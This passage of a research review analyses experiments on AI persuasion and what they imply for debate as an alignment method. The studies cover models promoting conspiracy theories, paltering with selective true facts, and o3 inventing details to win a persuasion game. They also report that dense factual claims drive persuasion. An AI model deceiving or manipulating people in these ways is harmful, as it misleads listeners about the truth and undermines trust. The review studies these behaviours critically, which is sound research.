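| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models could lie, the true side had no consistent advantage. The difference between promoting and debunking theories was not statistically significant in either of the first two experiments. Among the three newer models in the table, two did better at promoting theories and one at debunking them, and the averages for the two directions are almost identical (20.1 and 20.3).

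The figures are changes from each person's first rating, because the experiments had no control group that talked about something else. If people tended to lower their rating by a point or two when asked again, as the control groups did in 2024, the figures slightly understate the effect of promoting a theory and slightly overstate the effect of debunking it. Correcting for this could change which effect is larger in the first two rows, but it wouldn't give either side a large advantage.

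Participants didn't seem to notice when the model gave them less accurate information. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the model's claims in favour of a theory were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against one. Yet participants rated the arguments in favour as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and more informative.

Costello and colleagues found some signs that being right helps the persuader. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since the average participant started at 55 and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

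Debunking and promoting a theory differed more clearly in their effects on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post against the theory rose by 22.2 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share who would publish a post in favour of it rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. This is speculative, but judges may favour the truth more than belief ratings suggest if giving a verdict in a debate feels more like publishing a post than like privately changing one's mind.

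### When the model has to be accurate

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking stayed about as effective. The drop has two causes, and one is that falsehoods are hard to defend honestly.

In 14.8% of conversations, the model with this instruction did not try to promote the theory, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still promoted the theory and achieved about 64% of the effect it had without the instruction, or roughly 7.6 points. These numbers nearly reproduce the overall result:

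$$0.852\times 7.6+0.148\times(-14.4)\approx 4.3.$$

The instruction removed about seven points, about four through weaker persuasion and three because the model failed to argue its side. Only the four points from weaker persuasion bear on whether falsehoods are harder to defend. That figure is uncertain, because the theories the model agreed to promote may have had the most facts in their favour. When Costello and colleagues compared promotion with debunking only in conversations where the model would have argued either side, debunking led by 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1.

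A model can evidently mislead people without making many false claims. It can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion, a practice known as *paltering*. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted people's beliefs the most when promoting conspiracy theories, yet it made false claims 40.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to think that models persuade more by lying more.

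GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This is encouraging about what developers can build, but it doesn't show that people resist falsehoods, since most of these participants never heard an argument for one.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment (an earlier version appeared under Schoenegger's name) is a cleaner test because the questions had definite answers and participants earned money for getting them right. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 points to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell by 15.1 points to 55.1%. Paid human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised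 accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

Being right helps the models persuade people quite a lot if each change in accuracy is divided by the largest change possible. People who already answer 70.2% of questions correctly can improve by at most 29.8 points, but they can get worse by 70.2. By this measure, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2/29.8) and made wrong about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1/70.2). For DeepSeek the shares are 34% and 23%. Without this adjustment, the models look slightly better at misleading people than at helping them.

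Being right may help the persuader for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the arguments. Many people who chose the right answer on their own presumably knew it, while those who chose the wrong one were often guessing, and people who know the answer are harder to move. The advantage would then come from what the audience already knew, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge doesn't know.

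The size of the advantage also depends on which of the paper's figures one uses. Liu and colleagues report both accuracy and how often people followed the persuader's advice. The two should be equal when the advice is right, but for Claude, accuracy was 82.4% and people followed the advice 88.6% of the time. Against the same baseline, the second figure would mean a gain of 18 points from true advice, more than the 15 points lost to false advice. With either figure, a motivated audience did not reliably reject false advice.

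Participants became warier over the ten questions. With each further question, the share who followed Claude's wrong advice fell by 1.6 points, with no significant decline for right advice. Participants followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. There was almost no drop for human persuaders who had failed in the same way. Meeting the same persuader repeatedly can therefore give listeners some protection, although general distrust also makes people reject good advice.

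### What this means for debate

The case for debate training assumes only that the truth is easier to defend once an opponent can reply. These results don't test that assumption, because the models were in effect consultants, arguing without an opposing debater. A judge could still pick the honest side in a debate, even if people believe a fluent falsehood as readily as a fluent truth when no opponent replies.

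A little notation keeps the two situations apart. Let $m_T$ be the number of points by which a model moves listeners when it argues unopposed for the truth, and $m_F$ the number when it argues unopposed for a falsehood. Let $r_T$ and $r_F$ be the share of each shift that survives the other side's reply. Suppose, for simplicity, that listeners weigh what is left of the two shifts against each other. Then a debate moves them towards the truth by

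$$r_T m_T-r_F m_F.$$

Conversations with a single model measure the shifts $m_T$ and $m_F$, which seem to be roughly equal when the model is free to lie. If they are equal, debate favours the truth as long as $r_T$ is greater than $r_F$. To use invented numbers, suppose both shifts are 12 points, and a reply removes a quarter of the shift towards the true claim but three quarters of the shift towards the false one. The debate then moves listeners 9 − 3 = 6 points towards the truth. But a true case that persuades better on its own could still lose if a dishonest opponent were good at making it look wrong.

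The 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories come close to measuring $r_F$. For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked with a model promoting a theory then had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during the second conversation and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first, so none of the falsehood's effect survived. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked with a debunking model also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

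Supporters of debate would hope for this result, but the test favoured the truth in several ways. Before the correction, people in the promotion group read a warning that the AI might have given them false information. The correcting model had seen the persuader's instructions and spoke last. Its task was to rebut false claims, so it had little to attack after an accurate debunking, whereas a real opponent would also attack true claims. A fairer estimate of $r_T$ would need a second model that argued as strongly as it could for the conspiracy theory after the debunking.

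The one-sided experiments raise a different problem for debate, because they suggest that judges will catch few falsehoods themselves. The opponent has to expose them within the length limit. Conversations in the first of the 2026 experiments averaged about 13 checkable claims. If a quarter of those in favour of a theory were false, an opponent would have three or four to expose, and a critic with 100 words might manage one or two. That could be enough if the judge distrusts a debater after one exposed falsehood, as the quiz participants began to distrust Claude.

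Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is harder to rebut than lying. Instructing the model to be accurate removed most of its false claims, yet it still persuaded people of false theories. An opponent who only points out errors would therefore leave much of that effect in place. They would also have to supply the missing context and explain why it changes the conclusion. But a dishonest opponent could invent context to undermine a true claim, and a judge who couldn't check it would face two confident, contradictory accounts.

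Conspiracy theories are also an unusually easy subject for an honest opponent, because people have spent years writing rebuttals of the famous ones. In a debate about a new scientific result, the opponent would have no existing rebuttals to use and would have to find the flaw alone. Experiments on recent events come somewhat closer to that situation. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers tested conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when there were few established facts to cite. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter theories at this early stage. In the tested conversations, though, nobody argued for the conspiracy in reply.

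Methods that make models more persuasive in conversation can also make their claims less accurate. A debater trained against a capable opponent should lose when it invents evidence, as long as the opponent notices and the judge believes the opponent. Otherwise, debate training could reward the same skill at presenting false evidence that persuaded people in these experiments.

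## What makes a model persuasive in conversation?

The conversations about conspiracy theories were no longer persuasive when the model couldn't present counterevidence. Political opinions depend less on any single fact, so evidence might matter less there than shared values, a good story or knowledge of the listener. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared these explanations in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and the researchers varied the model, its instructions and its knowledge of the participant to see what changed that figure.

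### Conversation and scale

Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

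People who had a conversation probably also saw many more arguments than people who read the 200-word text, since conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read 200 words in about one. The extra arguments, rather than the back-and-forth, could explain why the conversations were more persuasive. A fairer comparison would give the other group a text as long as the conversation.

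A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The effect of the American election chatbots lasted about as well, and that of the 2024 conspiracy conversations lasted much better. Perhaps the difference arises because people rarely hear debunked evidence for a conspiracy defended again, while they soon hear the case against a policy like higher taxes.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Across all models, each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training came with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). On that trend, a model with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would add only about 3.2 points to the 10.6 those models achieved. The trend is also a poor guide to individual models. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which took roughly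 five times as much computation by outside estimates, and 9.1 for Grok 3, which took roughly twelve times as much. What developers do after the initial training evidently matters at least as much as scale. Debate training happens at that later stage, so it could plausibly change how persuasive a model is.

### Facts, stories and values

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Another was to tell stories, and another was to point to signs that similar people already agreed. In *moral reframing*, the model presented its position as an expression of the listener's own values. In *deep canvassing*, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, it drew out the listener's views at length before arguing. The debate instruction was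 to use rhetorical devices from speeches in the UK Parliament. The last instruction described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

Models with the information instruction moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the basic instruction. No other instruction, including the one to use parliamentary rhetoric, gained more than 1.37 points over the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques may still suit human campaigners, since people may find an AI less empathetic. A conversation of at most ten turns also leaves little time to argue after a long period of listening.

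To see why the information instruction worked, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They call this count information density, and this report calls it *claim density*. GPT-4o's counts correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion (a correlation of 0.77), and each additional claim came with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

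The slope of 0.30 fits the most persuasive conversations fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the combinations of model, instruction and training that should persuade people most. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average across all conditions. The extra claims would predict a gain of

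$$0.30\times(22.5-5.6)\approx 5.1\text{ points},$$

and the actual gain was 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5.

The number of claims may not be what makes replies persuasive. With only eight instructions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The instructions were randomly assigned, so they caused the differences in persuasion, but an instruction to supply facts probably also makes replies longer and more confident. And when the researchers used a reward model to choose the replies of openly available models, persuasion rose by 2.32 points while the number of claims rose by only 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that increase, so the chosen replies must also have been better in some other way. An experiment that varied the number of claims while keeping length and tone constant would help to separate these explanations.

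### Do more facts still help newer models?

Chen and colleagues gave their models exactly the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. In their August 2025 experiment on college tuition for immigrants, the effect was 21.0 points without the instruction and 19.6 with it. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.3 points without it and 13.9 with it. If the instruction had increased persuasion by 27%, as it did in the earlier experiments, the tuition effect would have been almost 27 points. The standard errors were about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 27 and 19.6.

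The results behind the average differed by developer. The information instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and, three months later, reduced GPT-5's by almost half. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it in both experiments, but those gains were small compared with their standard errors. The evidence that the instruction hurt OpenAI's models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped any of the others.

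One possible explanation is that newer models supply plenty of facts without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with a persuasion prompt and 60 issues from the 2025 experiments, and it made 2.0 claims per message instead of 0.7. But the conversations were shorter, so the difference per conversation was smaller, at about 8.5 claims compared with 5.6. If each further claim persuades less than the one before, an instruction to add more might achieve little. But it is hard to see why the instruction would make GPT-5 so much worse.

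The instruction may have displaced a more effective strategy, urging people to act. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often did this, for instance by suggesting that people sign a petition or call their representative. Of the ten strategies that Chen and colleagues had a model rate, this one was the most strongly associated with changes in opinion, with each extra point on the rating corresponding to a change of 0.38 points on the five-point scale. The causation could easily run the other way, though, because it makes more sense for a chatbot to suggest a petition to someone who has already been persuaded.

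Chen and colleagues found almost no association between changes in opinion and the use of named sources and numbers. Their rating measures something narrower than claim density, since a reply can make ten checkable claims without naming a source or giving a statistic, so the finding isn't direct evidence against the information account.

Facts were still central to persuasion in the conspiracy experiments. In *Just the facts*, a model that couldn't use counterevidence failed completely to persuade people. The lack of facts and evidence statistically accounted for 69% of the explained shortfall in persuasion, and the lack of sources and experts for most of the rest. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally. The objection is fair, but this failure suggests that some evidence is necessary when a belief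 depends on factual claims, though not that twenty claims are better than ten.

Listeners consider where a claim comes from when they weigh it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. The conspiracy conversations worked despite a similar warning, so disclosure probably leads people to discount what they hear but not ignore it.

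### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and it rated 81% of them above 50. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information instruction, compared with 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The newer release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

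The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* calls this a troubling trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The trade-off doesn't imply that people find false claims more convincing than true ones, as the most persuasive conditions show. The last two rows of this table are rough figures, calculated by multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate or inaccurate.

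| | Average of all conditions | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.8 |

The number of false claims rose sharply, but the number of true claims more than tripled. Either increase could have produced the extra persuasion, and we can't tell from the share of accurate claims which one did.

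Hackenburg and colleagues compared conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims persuaded people better. They also instructed one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that is not statistically significant. This second test is weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to expect a visible effect on opinions.

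Accuracy can also improve without loss of persuasion. When the researchers trained open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasion hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that errors make a model convincing.

The errors are more likely a by-product of making more claims. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it can reproduce accurately and continue with ones that are partly wrong or made up. The automated fact-checker might exaggerate the decline in accuracy, because obscure claims are harder to confirm. Professional fact-checkers validated it on 198 messages, all from the older release of GPT-4o and none from the conversations with the most claims.

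These results also give no reason to think that false claims persuade people less than true ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, as one would expect if false claims also helped to persuade. So rewarding a model for persuading people gives it little incentive to check its facts unless someone else does. In debate training, word limits leave less room for a case that relies on the number of claims.

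### Knowing the listener

A persuader might also succeed by fitting the argument to the person. In the 2025 experiments, some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons in their instructions. Others were trained on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine further details, such as age and party. In a third method, the reward model used the same details to choose between replies. The average effect was 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the debates with GPT-4.

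However, the models that weren't given personal information could still read what the participant typed, so the comparison measures the value of knowing about someone in advance rather than adapting to them during the conversation. The poor results of deep canvassing suggest that asking about people's views doesn't help much, but the models may have done it badly.

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want *theory of mind*. The standard test asks where a girl called Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, argue that such puzzles test only whether a model can predict someone's behaviour as an observer. A persuader must also find out what someone believes, work out how a particular statement would change those beliefs,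 and choose what to say. Moore and colleagues call this planning theory of mind, and designed a game that a persuader can't reliably win without it.

### A game with three proposals

In the game, a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and chooses the proposal that looks best given what it knows.

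The researchers arranged the effects so that the persuader has to be selective. The numbers below are invented but reproduce the paper's main example. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target values safety, speed and trust equally. A question mark means the target doesn't know about the effect at the start.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Looks like at first | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
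| A | 0 | +1 (?) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (?) | +1 (?) | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (?) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The target begins by choosing C. If the persuader reveals that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, the totals become 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C, and the target switches to A. If the persuader reveals everything, B wins. So the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold two others. The right choice of facts depends on what the target knows and values. If the target disliked fast development, telling it that A increases speed would be a mistake.

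In the *revealed* version of the game, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values. In the *hidden* version, it has to ask.

A persuader who revealed facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. The probability of winning with $n$ random disclosures, allowing repeats, is

$$\frac{7^n-2\times 6^n+5^n}{9^n}.$$

The denominator counts every possible sequence of $n$ disclosures, and $7^n$ of these avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each of the two necessary facts removes the sequences that miss that fact. Adding $5^n$ adds back the sequences that miss both, which the previous step subtracted twice. With few disclosures, the persuader probably misses a necessary fact, and with many it probably reveals a harmful one. The persuader does best with six disclosures, which win only 7.5% of the time.

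### From a rational bot to people

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact it was given and always chose the proposal with the highest total. It never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuaders were o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and 124 people. In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers gave them, and received a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a short survey. In both of these experiments, the targets didn't know whether they were talking to o3 or to a person. The table shows how often the target ended up with the persuader's proposal.

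| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 won about three times as often as people did when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but it did no better than chance when they were hidden. So o3 could work out which facts would suit a known target, but it couldn't find out the target's knowledge and values for itself and then use them.

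The model asked fewer questions than people did, 4.7 per hidden game compared with 6.1, and revealed about twice as many facts, 5.3 compared with 2.5. In at least one game, it revealed facts before asking what the bot wanted. It opened by praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, without knowing that the bot disliked both, and asked about the bot's preferences only several messages later. A successful human persuader first asked the bot what it was choosing and what it liked, then disclosed facts that matched the answers.

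Against people, o3's difficulty with hidden information largely disappeared. It won more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons, though only its leads in the revealed version were statistically significant. It rarely asked questions, averaging 0.4 in the hidden games of the second experiment, but still won half of those games. Human persuaders also asked people far fewer questions than they had asked the bot.

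Part of the explanation is that people are more helpful than the bot, and often mention what they want before the persuader asks. But if o3 had only used these hints to choose the right facts, the same facts should have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues checked this by calculating what the bot would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment. In the hidden version, it would have sided with o3 only 2% of the time, and with human persuaders just as rarely.

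People's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19% of the games they were better, so o3 did not talk people into bad choices. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its earlier choice, whereas a person might go along with o3 because doing so left them no worse off. Some of o3's success with people therefore comes from this difference in handling ties, not from clever rhetoric.

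In the third experiment, where people could change their minds about what mattered, o3 had more freedom. In a game about ocean energy, it told the target that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal helped or harmed marine life, so o3 made these details up. The target asked several sensible questions, received a confident answer to each, and chose o3's proposal.

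Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won by flooding the conversation with information, which would fit the findings on claim density. Their own data support this only weakly. The number of different facts a persuader revealed had no significant relationship with success in either experiment with people. In the second, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for the type of persuader. But the fact counts covered only the nine facts in the game and would miss invented details such as the artificial reefs, which may still have helped.

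### How far the result reaches

The experiments suggest that a model can persuade people without first working out what they know and want, because people volunteer information, accept harmless suggestions and respond to arguments that weren't tailored to them. A model's success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that it understands its listener. The same is true of human persuaders, who could question the bot carefully when they had to but mostly didn't question people that way.

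The experiments leave open whether o3 has a model of other minds. Its failure with the bot could come from trouble planning over several turns, or from the bot's unnatural, repetitive replies. The bot also relied on GPT-4o to recognise when a persuader had disclosed a fact, and in a sample of messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 disclosures that a human rater found. Both kinds of persuader may have lost some games as a result.

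The samples with human targets were also small. The researchers excluded more than half of the completed games because the target's first choice didn't match their values, which left o3 with only 18 revealed games and 23 hidden ones in the third experiment. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18. With the excluded games included, o3's lead in the hidden version of that experiment becomes statistically significant.

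Later models may do better with hidden information. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could create particular beliefs in fictional characters by moving people and objects between rooms, without talking. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model has to let him see her there and then move her when he isn't looking. GPT-5, released four months after o3, succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. All of the models, and the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which require hiding something.

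These tasks require planning, but the model directs everything the characters do and controls everything they see, so it never has to ask what anyone believes. The tasks are therefore closer to the revealed version of the game, where o3 already beat people. Slater and colleagues show that a later model can plan changes in belief, but they don't show that it has learned to find out what a stranger thinks.

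Debaters get little practice in drawing out what someone believes, because a debate judge typically reads the speeches and gives a verdict. If persuasion depended on this skill, debate training would do little to make a model more persuasive in conversation. The small benefit of personalisation and o3's success with people suggest that persuasion usually doesn't depend on it, at least for the models tested so far. Finding relevant facts and presenting them convincingly seems to matter more, and debaters do practise that.

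## Does persuasive skill carry over from one human setting to another?

People who compete in debating tournaments practise finding facts and presenting them convincingly, and a judge decides whether they win. If persuasion is one skill, this practice should also help them change people's minds in private conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested elite debaters in experiments published in 2026, mainly to find out whether AI could beat the best human persuaders. Later experiments and field evidence bear on whether persuasive skill also carries over from changing opinions to changing behaviour, and from paid studies to everyday life.

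### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The first three used the before-and-after ratings described earlier and ten British policy positions, and their typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Persuadees didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuader. The random laypeople were ordinary users of Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The selected laypeople had placed in the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific users in a four-round persuasion tournament with the same task. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The elite debaters had competed for almost nine years on average. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition,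 and four were world champions.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | Hourly pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | £12 | None |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | £140 | 7 days' notice |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice |

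The debaters did best, as we would expect if practice at winning debates before judges helps with other listeners. Their 3.6-point lead over random laypeople is too large to be chance. But the margin of error on a difference between two of these groups is about 2 points, so their leads over the selected laypeople (1.1 points) and the canvassers (1.4 points) could be due to chance.

Even the 3.6 points don't isolate what debating taught the debaters. They were given time to prepare and were paid for it, and the best of them could win £1,000, while the top random laypeople got £10. The debaters also voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other groups had to argue the same ones. People who reach international semifinals were probably also unusually articulate before they started debating.

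The selected laypeople give some idea of how much these things matter. They came within about a point of the debaters, presumably without years of competitive debating. But they had practised the exact task in about 13 conversations, compared with about five for the debaters, so the comparison may understate how much debating experience helps. The canvassers had the highest hourly pay, but no paid research time and no practice conversations.

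The typed format may also have hidden some skill, since debaters and canvassers are used to speaking. Here they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The researchers estimated how much persuasiveness varied among elite debaters and got zero, so there is no sign here that a debater's rank predicts how well they persuade a stranger. But with only about 18 conversations per debater, the researchers could easily have missed differences of a point or two.

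As an analogy for debate training, the result mildly supports the idea of a general persuasive skill. However, tournament judges are people, so the human debaters faced a new format but the same kind of audience. A model trained with a model judge would have to adapt to both a new format and a new kind of audience. Also, nobody measured how persuasive these debaters were before they learned to debate, so we can't calculate the gain we would need to show transfer. A better human test would teach randomly chosen people to debate and measure their persuasiveness before and after.

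### Why AI beat the debaters

AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled AI conversations from all three experiments, and by 6.0 points when they used only those from the debaters' own experiment. AI also led on each of the ten issues, and none of the estimates for individual human persuaders reached the AI average. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader.

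Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI that had beaten them. They gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk with the AI, reread their own conversations and see how far each had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

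The other intervention slowed the AI down. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. The researchers made a constrained version wait about 92 seconds and aim for about 51 words. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day. If $\bar E$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar M_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of data already collected, the next target was

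$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\bar M_t}{1-p_t}.$$

For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first third of the data would get a target of (51 − 20)/(2/3) = 46.5 words, which would bring its final average down to 51.

The full-speed AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). A computer randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions of the AI, so this is good evidence that the AI needs its usual length or speed to beat the debaters. The constraint changed both, so we can't tell which matters. Persuadees leaving early doesn't explain the result, because conversations with the constrained AI had about as many turns as those with the full-speed one.

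Listeners' ratings suggest that they mainly missed having the information. With the constrained AI, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much people felt understood and enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

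### What the claim counts can show

Across 13 human and AI conditions, a line fitted to the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions ($R^2 = 0.89$). This extends the information account from the 2025 experiments to human persuaders.

But the 89% figure describes group averages, and individual listeners vary far more than those averages. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the change in people's opinions has a standard deviation of 20 points within each condition, and that the condition averages have a standard deviation of 3. Differences between conditions then make up 9/(400 + 9), or about 2%, of the total variance. Even if claim counts explained 89% of those differences, they would be almost useless for predicting which listeners change their minds.

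As in the 2025 experiments, the correlation doesn't show that making more claims causes more persuasion, because conditions with more claims also had longer messages and usually an AI instead of a person. When Hackenburg and colleagues entered the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. That weakens the case for message length as the explanation, but it can't rule out every other difference between the conditions.

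Counting only accurate claims lowered the $R^2$ to 0.75, but with 13 averages, one or two unusual conditions could produce much of that drop. In the conversations themselves, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion, which is better evidence that accuracy made little difference.

A rough calculation shows where the claim account succeeds and where it struggles. The coached debaters' gain of 1.6 claims was a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The AI made 37 and led by 6.0 points before the coaching. If every doubling of claims adds the same amount, each doubling is worth

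$$\frac{6.0}{\log_2(37/3)}\approx 1.7\text{ points}.$$

At that rate, going from 3 claims to 4.6 should add about 1.0 point, which matches the gain from coaching. The debaters may have learned the right lesson from the AI but typed too slowly to apply it.

The constrained AI made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6. Based on the number of claims, it should have led them by about 2.3 points, but it didn't lead at all. People seem to have been more persuasive per claim. In a regression on all the conversations, people were also about 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Perhaps people choose claims that suit the listener better, or perhaps 12 claims in short messages are hard to take in.

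Hackenburg and colleagues can't explain why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them, which would weaken the hope that debate helps people find the truth. Whatever the reason, a debater under a strict word limit gets little practice at persuading people with a large number of claims.

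### From opinions to actions

A persuader who changes people's opinions may still fail to get them to act. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and the AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6.

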